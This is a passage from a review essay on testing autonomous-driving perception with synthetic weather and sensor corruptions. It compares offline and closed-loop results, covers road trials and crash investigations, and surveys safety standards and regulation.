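Plain retraining accounts for the whole gain here. The full method did no better on perturbed scans, but it achieved nearly the same precision with a smaller detector, which for PointRCNN used about half the memory. In a separate comparison with the full-size PointRCNN, sorting the scans raised precision on perturbed scans by 2.3 points over random order, so sorting may help when the network isn't also being shrunk.

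This design can't show robustness to unseen conditions, because the detector has trained on every condition in the test. The program that simulates snow produces regular patterns, such as in the spacing of false points, and a detector can learn to ignore those without learning anything about real snow. Earlier work gives reason to expect this. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one type of blur didn't prepare networks for other types, even though all blurs look similar to a person. The standard KITTI and nuScenes versions avoid the problem because, as *RoboFusion* (2024) points out, Dong and colleagues altered only the validation data.

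Han and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test real bad weather. With the same tools, they could have trained on five perturbations and tested on the sixth, leaving out each one in turn, or trained at level 4 and tested at the other levels. Training with one snow simulator and testing with another would show whether the detector had only learned the quirks of the first. Their result is still useful to a developer who knows which faults to expect and can imitate them accurately, such as when a LiDAR sensor is known to lose a certain share of its points.

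### Synthetic and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' scores on simulated corruptions, such as fog, predict their scores on real ones. They took semantic segmentation models for camera images, all trained on Cityscapes, and tested them on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations at level 3 and on ACDC, a set of street images taken in real fog, night, rain and snow. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores correlated across models.

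| Synthetic perturbation | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic perturbations are a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim and adds that researchers therefore don't need to record images of those conditions outdoors. The results for individual conditions don't support this. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other explains, is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Scores in synthetic fog are therefore of little use for choosing a model for real fog.

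The operators probably explain part of the failure. ImageNet-C fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph, so it covers near and distant objects alike, and the brightness operator, used here to represent night, makes images lighter. More surprisingly, simulated frost on the lens predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as simulated fog did, which suggests that even the high correlations may not come from realistic weather. Models that are better in general tend to score higher on every altered set, and that alone would produce a positive correlation. ACDC includes matching images in clear conditions, so a stricter study could compare how much performance each model loses in real and in synthetic weather.

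A high correlation also means only that the models rank similarly on synthetic and real data; their scores can still differ. If three models score 60, 50 and 40 in synthetic snow and 35, 25 and 15 in real snow, the correlation is perfect, but every synthetic score is 25 points too high. A carmaker therefore can't tell from the synthetic result whether a detector is good enough for real snow.

There is less evidence for 3D detection. Dong and colleagues simulated the effects of weather on LiDAR with physical models. They state that performance in simulated weather is consistent with performance in real bad weather, but accept that a gap remains. Their benchmark also applies only one perturbation at a time, while a car may encounter several problems at once, such as snow and an unusual vehicle.

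Recordings of real weather avoid the problem of realism, but the datasets are small. *FogDrive* counts 101 images in Foggy Driving, about 7,000 frames in the snow dataset CADC, and 4,006 images in ACDC, roughly 1,000 of them with fog. Nobody can set the density of real fog, so it's hard to compare a camera and a LiDAR at the same severity. Dong and colleagues add that the cities, vehicles and sensors in these datasets differ from those in the large training sets. If a detector trained on nuScenes does badly on CADC, the cause could be the snow, the different LiDAR or the Canadian streets.

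Researchers also use synthetic fog to prepare models for real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a simulator that adds physically consistent fog to camera and LiDAR data together. Training on fog of mixed densities gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on a third more data with a single density. They conclude that varied synthetic fog is valuable for pretraining a model before it learns from real fog. However, synthetic fog that is useful for training can still be a poor measure of how the finished model will perform.

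### When the label no longer holds

All these tests reuse the original labels, which assumes that the alteration hasn't changed the right answer. A pedestrian 60 metres away may return only five LiDAR points. In fog with *a* = 0.02, the simple operator keeps each point with a probability of 30% and has a 17% chance of deleting all five. If the operator instead removes 90% of points at random, the chance is 59%. When all five are deleted, the label still requires a detection, although the scan contains no points from the pedestrian.

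Whether this is a flaw depends on the test's purpose. The pedestrian is still on the road, so the miss is a real danger, and counting it shows that LiDAR alone isn't enough in such fog. In a comparison of two LiDAR detectors, however, counting such misses adds failures that neither could avoid. Keeping labels for objects with no remaining LiDAR points may also limit what retraining can achieve. Han and colleagues kept all the original labels, and on a second dataset their retrained version of PointRCNN gained 15 points of precision on perturbed scans for cars within 30 metres but only 0.02 points beyond 50 metres. A benchmark could report objects with no remaining LiDAR points separately.

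Generative models make the problem worse because they can change an image's content as well as its quality. Such a model produces images from a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a test tool can vary those numbers until the system under test fails. This allows changes that a fog formula cannot make, such as turning a summer street into a winter one, but it may also remove a cyclist or add a pedestrian. If the detector reports the new scene correctly, scoring it against the original labels then counts a miss for the cyclist or a false detection for the pedestrian.

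In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated tests remain valid. Their tool changes a description of the input, such as the points that define the strokes of a handwritten digit, rather than the pixels themselves. It concentrates on the parts that most influence the network's answer. Human assessors judged about 90% of the failure-causing inputs to be realistic, but found that only about 70% still had the original label. If someone bends a 7 until it looks like a 1, a network that answers "1" is right, but the test counts it as a failure. At that rate, up to 30 of every 100 reported failures may not be real failures. The study used film reviews, digits and simulated roads, so the rate for street photographs could be quite different. It is still high enough that a team using generated images should have people check a sample of the failures before acting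 on them.

### Using the scores

Within one benchmark, developers can use scores on altered recordings to rank detectors and find specific weaknesses, such as TransFusion's dependence on a full set of LiDAR beams. Altered recordings are also well suited to regression checks, in which a developer reruns the same tests after every change to the software. Because the recordings and random seeds stay the same, a sudden drop in a detector's score in simulated rain almost certainly comes from the update. These checks should include the clean recordings too. In Han and colleagues' study, plain retraining raised SECOND's precision for cars by 5.7 points on perturbed scans but lowered it by 3.6 points on clean ones, and most driving conditions are closer to the clean scans.

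An average over perturbations gives each one the same weight, however rare it is on the road. CMT clearly beats TransFusion in *MultiCorrupt*'s overall figure. But multiplying the shares in the table by the clean scores gives TransFusion 70.0 points in darkness against CMT's 69.1, while CMT leads in fog by 58.8 to 53.4. For a fleet that drove only in darkness or fog, TransFusion would have the higher average if darkness made up more than about 86% of the time. Weather records and fleet data can supply the weights for fog and night. For a miscalibrated sensor or a partly blocked lens, a manufacturer would need to count how often the fault occurs in its own cars.

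The scores also don't measure how a late detection would affect the car's driving. If fog delays the detection of a pedestrian by half a second, the score includes only a few missed frames, but a car at 30 km/h would travel about 4 metres further before braking, and a car at 80 km/h about 11 metres further. That distance could decide whether the car stops in time. To observe this effect, a tester has to apply the perturbation while the model is steering, as the tool PerturbationDrive does.

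## Tests in simulation and on a moving vehicle

In a closed-loop test, the driving system's output moves a simulated or real car. In an offline test, the images come from a recorded drive, so if the network steers too far left, the next image still shows the view from the middle of the lane, where the recorded car was. A perturbation that looks mild in an offline test can therefore still put a car off the road, and one that leads to a poor offline score may do no harm.

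### How errors grow or fade

Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles drives at 20 km/h, and its camera takes 30 images a second. If the network turns the front wheels half a degree too far left for every image, the car will be almost a metre off its path after 25 metres (4.5 seconds, or 135 images), unless something corrects it. If the network instead turns the wheels 10 degrees too far for just one image, the car will be only about 30 centimetres off after the same distance.

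The usual offline score for steering is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors across images. The MSE is 0.25 for the constant error and 0.74 for the single error, so the single error scores about three times worse even though it is less dangerous.

If the car drifts, a network that has learned to return to the middle of the lane will steer back. A network trained only on images from well-centred drives may have had no examples of the view from the edge of the lane, so its errors can grow as the car moves further off centre.

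Brief errors are dangerous when a planner acts on them. A LiDAR system with five scans a second might detect a parked car, lose it for two scans and then detect it again. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h travels 2.2 metres in those 0.4 seconds. If its planner doesn't store the parked car's position, the vehicle may steer back towards the car and then have to swerve harder when the system detects it again. The detection rate over the whole drive could still be above 95%.

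*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and closed-loop tests of three networks that turn camera images into steering angles. Running the more than 700 scenarios took about 350 hours in a commercial simulator. Many of the safety violations in the closed-loop tests came from small errors that accumulated, and the offline tests missed these violations. But every large offline error led to a severe violation in the simulator.

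Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the two kinds of test agree, which would let a developer skip the one that takes more resources. They found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

### Injecting faults in a simulator

AVFI (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) was an early tool for injecting faults into a complete driving system. The researchers connected it to CARLA, an open-source city simulator, and to a network that drives with one camera. AVFI alters each camera image before it reaches the network. It can also corrupt LiDAR and GPS readings, imitate hardware faults, delay messages and add noise to the network's weights.

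AVFI measures a fault's effects by the share of trips the car completes in time, the number of traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between the fault and the first violation. A longer time gives the system more opportunity to detect the fault and recover.

In preliminary results, sensor faults made the success rate more variable, and delays between the network's decision and the car's response caused many more violations. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during a 30-frame delay, which Jha and colleagues describe as "a mere 2 s".

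*Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey, lists two successors, Kayotee and DriveFI. According to *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), DriveFI uses a statistical model to find the faults and situations most likely to violate safety conditions. It finds dangerous cases more efficiently than random injection, but the share of selected cases that end in a violation doesn't measure how often violations would happen on the road.

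PerturbationDrive began as a tool for camera images only, with a much larger set of perturbations. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds from the literature and kept 32. They dropped those that could make an image useless even to a human driver, such as large rotations. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, and a simulator running at 30 images a second allows only 33.3.

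They tested a version of DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and speed commands. For each perturbation, it drove on ten roads at five severities in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. Without perturbations, it completed every road in both simulators. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for some of the perturbations.

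| Perturbation | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| False colours | 24 | 82 |
| Snow | 30 | 96 |
| Fog | 54 | 90 |
| JPEG compression | 66 | 98 |
| Changed contrast | 90 | 52 |

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the differences to how the simulators model a car. Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from the commands. But they also trained a separate network in each simulator, so some of the differences may come from the networks.

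The closed-loop runs also show how the car failed. In Udacity, all 35 failures in snow happened because the car left the road. With JPEG compression, 16 of the 17 failures happened because the car took more than 200 seconds to finish, which an offline steering score would miss.

The 2025 study can't show how well offline scores predict driving, because its offline tests used a different model, which labels each pixel of a street scene. Impulse noise was among the most harmful perturbations for that model but hardly affected the driving network. The difference in tasks could explain this even if testing in a closed loop had no effect.

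*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version that also works with CARLA. Its rain and snow move naturally from frame to frame, and drops can stick to the simulated lens and slide down it. This matters in a closed loop because a drop that covers a pedestrian for a second has a different effect from drops that jump to new positions in every image.

To set the highest severity, three people independently increased each static perturbation until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The tool's maximum is just below that point. Most benchmarks of altered recordings have no such human reference for severity.

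The tool can also search for combinations of road and perturbation that make the system fail. With the default settings, a search can require 7,500 simulated drives of 30 seconds each, or more than 60 hours of simulated time. To guide the search, Leonhard and colleagues ranked the perturbations by how much each had worsened DAVE-2's driving in 2,450 earlier runs. A different driving network might need a different ranking.

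### From a simulated car to a physical one

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale physical car with a simulated copy that had the same camera settings and steering range, using three networks that keep a car on its track. The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable between the two cars, but the cars took different paths. The finding supports using simulated images in place of real ones in offline tests, but not assuming that the cars will then drive alike.

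They also ran 642 simulations with damaged images and with adversarial examples. Ordinary damage caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in simulation. Adversarial examples affected the physical car less than the simulated one, possibly because they often depend on exact pixel values, which a real camera doesn't reproduce reliably.

Despite these differences, Stocco and colleagues used the simulator to halve the number of tests on the physical car. They estimated a network's uncertainty in the simulator by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its outputs varied. These estimates helped them choose which tests were worth repeating on the car.

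Test results from one driving system may not apply to another, even on identical roads. In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2025/2026), Ali converted more than 32,000 test roads from one simulator format to another with almost no loss of shape. Many tests still had different outcomes with a different driving model.

### A full-size car on a public street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) reported tests of 72 perturbations with a Volkswagen Passat. The car could run two driving systems. One was a small network modelled on DAVE-2, which turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other, Autoware Mini, removes the ground from each LiDAR scan, clusters the remaining points and draws a box around each cluster. It then uses a map to plan a path around the boxes.

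The 72 perturbations are 41 for cameras, taken from PerturbationDrive, and 31 for LiDAR, mostly from 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt. The results section refers to 42 camera perturbations, but the results table has 41 rows. The test car drove at 20 km/h on a 450-metre urban street with three curves and no lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane.

The study includes more than 740 test runs, but the car moved in only 149 of them.

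| Kind of test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Offline, on a recording of 128 seconds | 298 |
| On the car's computers, with recorded data, to measure speed | 298 |
| On the road, with perturbations | 119 |
| On the road, to evaluate a retrained network | 30 |

Driving the whole street at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds, so the 149 drives lasted less than three and a half hours in total. The 48 hours of real-world driving that the paper reports must therefore include much more than these tests.

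### Why some weather models are too slow

The recording has 30 images and five LiDAR scans a second, so a new image arrives every 33 ms and a new scan every 200 ms. If a perturbation takes longer to apply, it falls behind the sensor, and the car reacts to an old view of the road. A crash in simulated fog could then be due to the delay instead of the fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore used only perturbations within these limits in the road tests.

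Five camera perturbations were too slow, including fog, which took 288 ms per image. Fog was fast enough in the 2025 simulator tests, where the images had a fifth as many pixels.

Among the LiDAR perturbations, 11 of 31 exceeded the limit at one or more severities. The two slowest were snow models that calculate how snow scatters the laser light. They took 22 and 36 seconds per scan on average, and the car would have travelled 200 metres in the longer time. The physics-based models of rain and fog took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds. The paper's text describes a third snow model as fast enough, but its table gives an average of 0.874 seconds for that model, which was not part of the road tests.

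As a substitute, the researchers wrote faster versions that are more likely to delete points farther away and that add false echoes near the sensor. These take less than 2 ms on average, but their effects differ in strength from the physical models' effects. Offline, the system kept 77% of its detections in the fast fog, compared with 88% and 95% in the two physical fog models. It kept 89% in the fast snow, compared with 35% and 43% in the two slowest snow models.

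Lambertenghi and colleagues call the fast fog more effective because it does more harm, but extra harm isn't an advantage for a developer who wants to know how the car would behave in fog. The car collided at all three severities of the fast fog, but this doesn't show that it would collide in real fog of comparable density.

Even perturbations within the limits add some delay. Adding either of two kinds of noise to the points of individual vehicles took about 110 ms per scan, during which the car travelled 0.6 metres, and both kinds led to collisions at all three severities. Delay can't fully explain the collisions, because the car completed the route with another perturbation that took 114 ms. Running the car with unaltered scans and the same delay would separate the effect of the delay from that of the noise.

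### Where offline scores and driving disagreed

For the camera system, the offline score is the MSE between the steering commands for altered and unaltered images, averaged over five severities. The errors are measured in radians of steering-wheel angle, so an MSE of 0.35 corresponds to a typical error of 34 degrees. On the road, the researchers began at level 5, the highest severity, and tried lower levels only after a failure.

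| Camera perturbation | Offline MSE | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangles | 1.62 | failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | completed at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (altered contrast) | 0.65 | completed at level 5, with very unsteady steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | failed at level 5 |
| High-pass filter (emphasises edges) | 0.10 | collided at level 5 after 96% of the route |

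JPEG compression did less damage than raindrops by the offline score but more on the road. Averaging over severities doesn't explain the reversal, because even at its worst severity, JPEG compression had an MSE of 0.73, below the average for raindrops.

One likely reason is that the MSE weights every image equally, although steering errors matter more in some places. Failures with the camera system clustered at a few points along the street, including the start and the curves in the middle. An error beside a parked car in a curve can cause a collision, while the same error on a clear stretch may leave enough time to recover.

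For the LiDAR system, the offline score is the share of the original detections that remain after the perturbation. The study's numbering of the LiDAR severities is inconsistent, so this table gives only the number of failed runs.

| LiDAR perturbation | Detections kept | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | 2 of 3 runs failed |
| Random thinning of points (MultiCorrupt) | 74% | completed its only run |
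| Fewer beams | 75% | 2 of 3 runs failed |
| Uniform noise | 94% | 1 of 2 runs failed |
| Thinning of points (3D-Corruptions-AD) | 97% | 2 of 3 runs failed |
| Uniform noise on vehicles only | 97% | all 3 runs failed |

All the failures in this table were collisions. With uniform noise, the car collided after 10% of the route, although the system had kept 94% of its detections in offline tests. With MultiCorrupt's random thinning, the system lost a quarter of its detections, but the car still completed the route.

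The offline score ignores false detections, which might explain part of this contrast. Deleting points rarely creates new objects, whereas noise could produce extra clusters that the planner tries to avoid. The score also ignores how long an object is missing. During the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think this may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

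They also report that the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres. But this figure covers only completed runs, so it doesn't describe what the system detected before a collision.

The milder of the two thinning perturbations, which kept 97% of detections, led to collisions, while the stronger one did not. They remove points in different ways, which could explain the difference, but chance is also a plausible explanation. The researchers drove about once at each severity they tried, so a single result is weak evidence of a perturbation's effect. They used three unperturbed drives as a reference for the car's path, but three are too few to rule out occasional failures without any perturbation. A system that fails in one of every five unperturbed drives would still complete three in a row about half the time.

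Across all perturbations, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that some offline scores correlated with failures. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.56 between offline MSE and failures on the road for the camera system, and 0.40 between lost detections and failures for the LiDAR system. Errors in the position of detected objects did not correlate significantly with failures.

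They also compared the five worst cases offline with the five worst on the road. None matched for the camera system when they ranked cases by MSE offline and failure rate on the road, and two matched for the LiDAR system. This comparison is weaker evidence than the correlations because there was only about one drive per severity, so the failure rate of a case is usually 0% or 100%. More than 30 camera cases failed, and many of them tie for worst on the road, which makes the choice of five largely arbitrary.

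### Driving in real rain, mud and glare

PerturbationDrive can also supply altered images for training. In the 2025 simulator study, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on perturbed drives, then tested it on new road shapes in Udacity's simulated weather. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, which suggests that the extra driving data contributed to the gains as well as the perturbations.

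The largest gain reported in that study, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint: the 5% should be 50%. The percentages fit 14 roads instead of the stated 15, and the study reports seven failures before retraining, which is half of 14.

The 2026 study tested this kind of training in real conditions. The researchers made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and its severity at random, and fine-tuned the camera network on both sets of images. They then drove the full street with the original and the fine-tuned network, three times each in five conditions.

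| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Fine-tuned network, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs, while the original network completed only one. In glare, the original network collided every time, twice before covering 15% of the street. The fine-tuned network also stayed closer to the reference path in every condition, including normal weather.

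Chance variation between drives is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the study compares only one network of each kind, and two networks trained on the same data can drive differently. The fine-tuned network also received more training, on a set about twice as large. A third network with the same amount of extra training on clean images would show how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

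This is still stronger evidence for training on altered data than the KITTI results of Han and colleagues, because the mud, water and sunlight were real. Han and colleagues tested their retrained LiDAR detectors on the same simulated perturbations used in retraining. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that even simple perturbations can help, without closely imitating real weather.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust simulated raindrops as a test. The original network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but failed all three drives with real ones. The drives took place on different days, and the route for the simulated raindrops was shorter, so the comparison isn't exact. The results for glare agreed better, since the original network failed with both simulated and real glare.

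### Reconciling the studies

Ul Haq and colleagues found that large offline errors always led to severe violations. The 2026 study emphasises that offline scores predict driving performance poorly, but in its road tests large offline errors also led to failures. Eight of its camera perturbations had an average MSE above 1.0, and all six that were fast enough to test on the road caused failures. Of the 30 perturbations with a lower MSE that also ran on the car, nine caused failures.

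A high offline error was therefore a good warning of unsafe driving for these camera networks, but a low one didn't mean the car would drive safely. A high error didn't always lead to failure either. The MSE for raindrops peaked at 1.88, yet the car still completed the route at the highest raindrop severity. Developers could use offline tests to find serious weaknesses early, but they would still need closed-loop tests of the perturbations that look mild.

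Differences in task and measure explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues measured errors against the correct steering angle, while the 2026 study measured how far the commands moved from those the network gave on clean images. A perturbation could move a command closer to the correct one and still count as an error by the second measure. In the LiDAR system, several steps lie between a lost detection and a steering command, so its offline score is less directly connected to the car's path.

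The 2026 study can't separate the effects of the sensor from those of the software, because its camera system is a single network and its LiDAR system is a sequence of separate programs. It therefore doesn't show whether cameras or LiDAR are safer in general. The study also didn't repeat the tests in a simulated copy of the street, so it doesn't show how well a simulator would have predicted the collisions. The comparison by Stocco and colleagues addresses that question directly, but with a small car on a track without traffic.

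All the road results come from one vehicle at 20 km/h on one street. The camera network was trained on the same street, though in autumn, and the tests took place in winter. The route had no intersections or pedestrian crossings and the speed was fixed, so the tests provide little evidence of how late detections affect braking for a pedestrian or a red light. The camera network is also much smaller than current driving systems, and the LiDAR system groups points by geometry instead of using a trained detector.

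None of these studies retrains a driving system on faulty labels and then lets it drive. The LiDAR system in the 2026 study couldn't be used for this, because its clustering step doesn't learn from labelled examples. A simulator would allow the experiment without risk to anyone. Researchers could train one detector on complete labels and another on labels that omit distant pedestrians, then connect each to the same planner. They could repeat the training and the drives several times and compare how far from a pedestrian the car begins to brake with each detector.

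## Road incidents, safety standards and the place of data tests

No public investigation appears to have traced a road crash to faulty training data. The closest is an inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust, which was still open in October 2026. Other investigations have found causes that better training data would not have fixed, such as a deliberate design choice or a wrong answer from a human assistant.

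### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, the next stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

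NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

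These findings describe particular crashes, and NHTSA has raised "concerns" about the system but hasn't concluded that it has a safety defect. The engineering analysis also covers the updated version, and NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the inquiry as under way after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026. The driver in that crash said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

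Tesla told NHTSA about "data and labeling limitations" in its crash records, which kept the company from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Tesla was not saying that its training labels were wrong.

NHTSA has since asked Tesla directly about the training data. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, covers two versions of the software that detects poor visibility. For each version, Tesla had to give the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. NHTSA also asked for ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the software, and the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. The answers were due on 12 August.

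With those answers, investigators could check whether the software had learned from enough dusty or foggy scenes. To tell whether a shortage had caused a crash, someone would also have to add the missing examples, retrain the software and run both versions on the recordings from the crashes. Outsiders can't do this, and they may never see the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction.

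### Crashes with other causes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night while their hands-free BlueCruise system was on, and three people died. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, gives the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. One driver was distracted, and the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. In the San Antonio crash, the car's automation also contributed because it couldn't detect and respond to the stationary vehicle.

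Part of that inability was intentional. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for an object that its sensors have never detected moving. The two cars were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and that needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function without this cutoff, but it requires a high-confidence detection from camera and radar together, and Ford wouldn't have expected it to react in such conditions.

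The cruise control would have ignored a stopped car even if the sensors had detected it correctly, so better labels could not have changed what it did. An offline test that counts detections would not expose this behaviour. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's account that the system worked as designed but had a dangerous limit.

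Software that detects poor visibility involves a similar compromise. Suppose visibility is dangerously low in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software recognises 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the software then misses more of the dangerous minutes. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility, and why in 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

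A person can also give the car a wrong answer while it is driving. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car drove past, and there was no crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The answer resembles a wrong label, but it affected one decision and did not come from the training set. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that by November NHTSA was examining whether a software fix had worked, because reports of Waymos illegally passing school buses had continued.

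An older case, from 2018, comes closer to a fault of perception. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. The NTSB identified a design that made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though a shortage of training examples might produce similar confusion. It gave the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

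### What the standards ask for

Four documents guide engineers who have to argue that a car's automation is safe. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. It recommends fault injection by name, most strongly for functions with the highest risk rating. In fault injection, engineers corrupt a signal or variable and check that a safety mechanism detects the fault and responds. Feeding a frozen camera image to a perception system fits this description well, but retraining a detector on wrong labels does not, because the fault is in the training data and the car may have no mechanism meant to detect it.

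A detector can miss a car in fog without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, where the system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that cause a hazardous reaction, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and the aim is to make the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small. Altered recordings are useful once a team has identified a condition, because the team can increase its severity until the system fails, but they help much less with hazards that nobody has thought of.

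ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", so it has gone through less review than a full ISO standard. It treats a dataset as a part of the system with its own life cycle. Developers set safety requirements for the data, analyse how errors or gaps in the data could lead to a hazard, and verify the data against the requirements. A mutation experiment can provide measurements for the analysis, for example by showing that missing boxes harm a detector more than slightly misplaced ones. Developers do not have to use this method and could instead rely on audits or expert judgement.

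UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers can largely choose their own tests, but the argument should cover training data and sensor faults. The standard also calls for measurements during operation to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold. A mutation result can be one piece of evidence but would not meet the standard on its own.

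### What the law requires

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to follow any of the four documents. The NTSB criticised the lack of federal guidelines for partial automation and the lack of any requirement to record how it behaved before a crash. A recently issued federal standard for emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes, but it tests the finished car and sets no conditions for the training data. By contrast, Tesla is legally required to answer NHTSA's questions about its datasets, and failing to answer fully can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

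European countries and many others approve a vehicle type before sale, usually under UN regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires one form of fault injection, in which the approval test simulates the failure of individual units and checks the response. The regulation doesn't require anyone to retrain a model on damaged data.

The UN has also prepared a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, scheduled its vote for June 2026. Countries then have six months to object under the 1958 agreement governing these regulations, so the earliest the rules could become binding was about the end of 2026.

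The EU AI Act sets data and robustness requirements for high-risk systems, but they don't apply directly to products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 15 requires the systems to withstand errors and faults. The European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components, but a carmaker can't yet be refused type approval on the grounds that its training labels break Article 10.

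### What developers say in public

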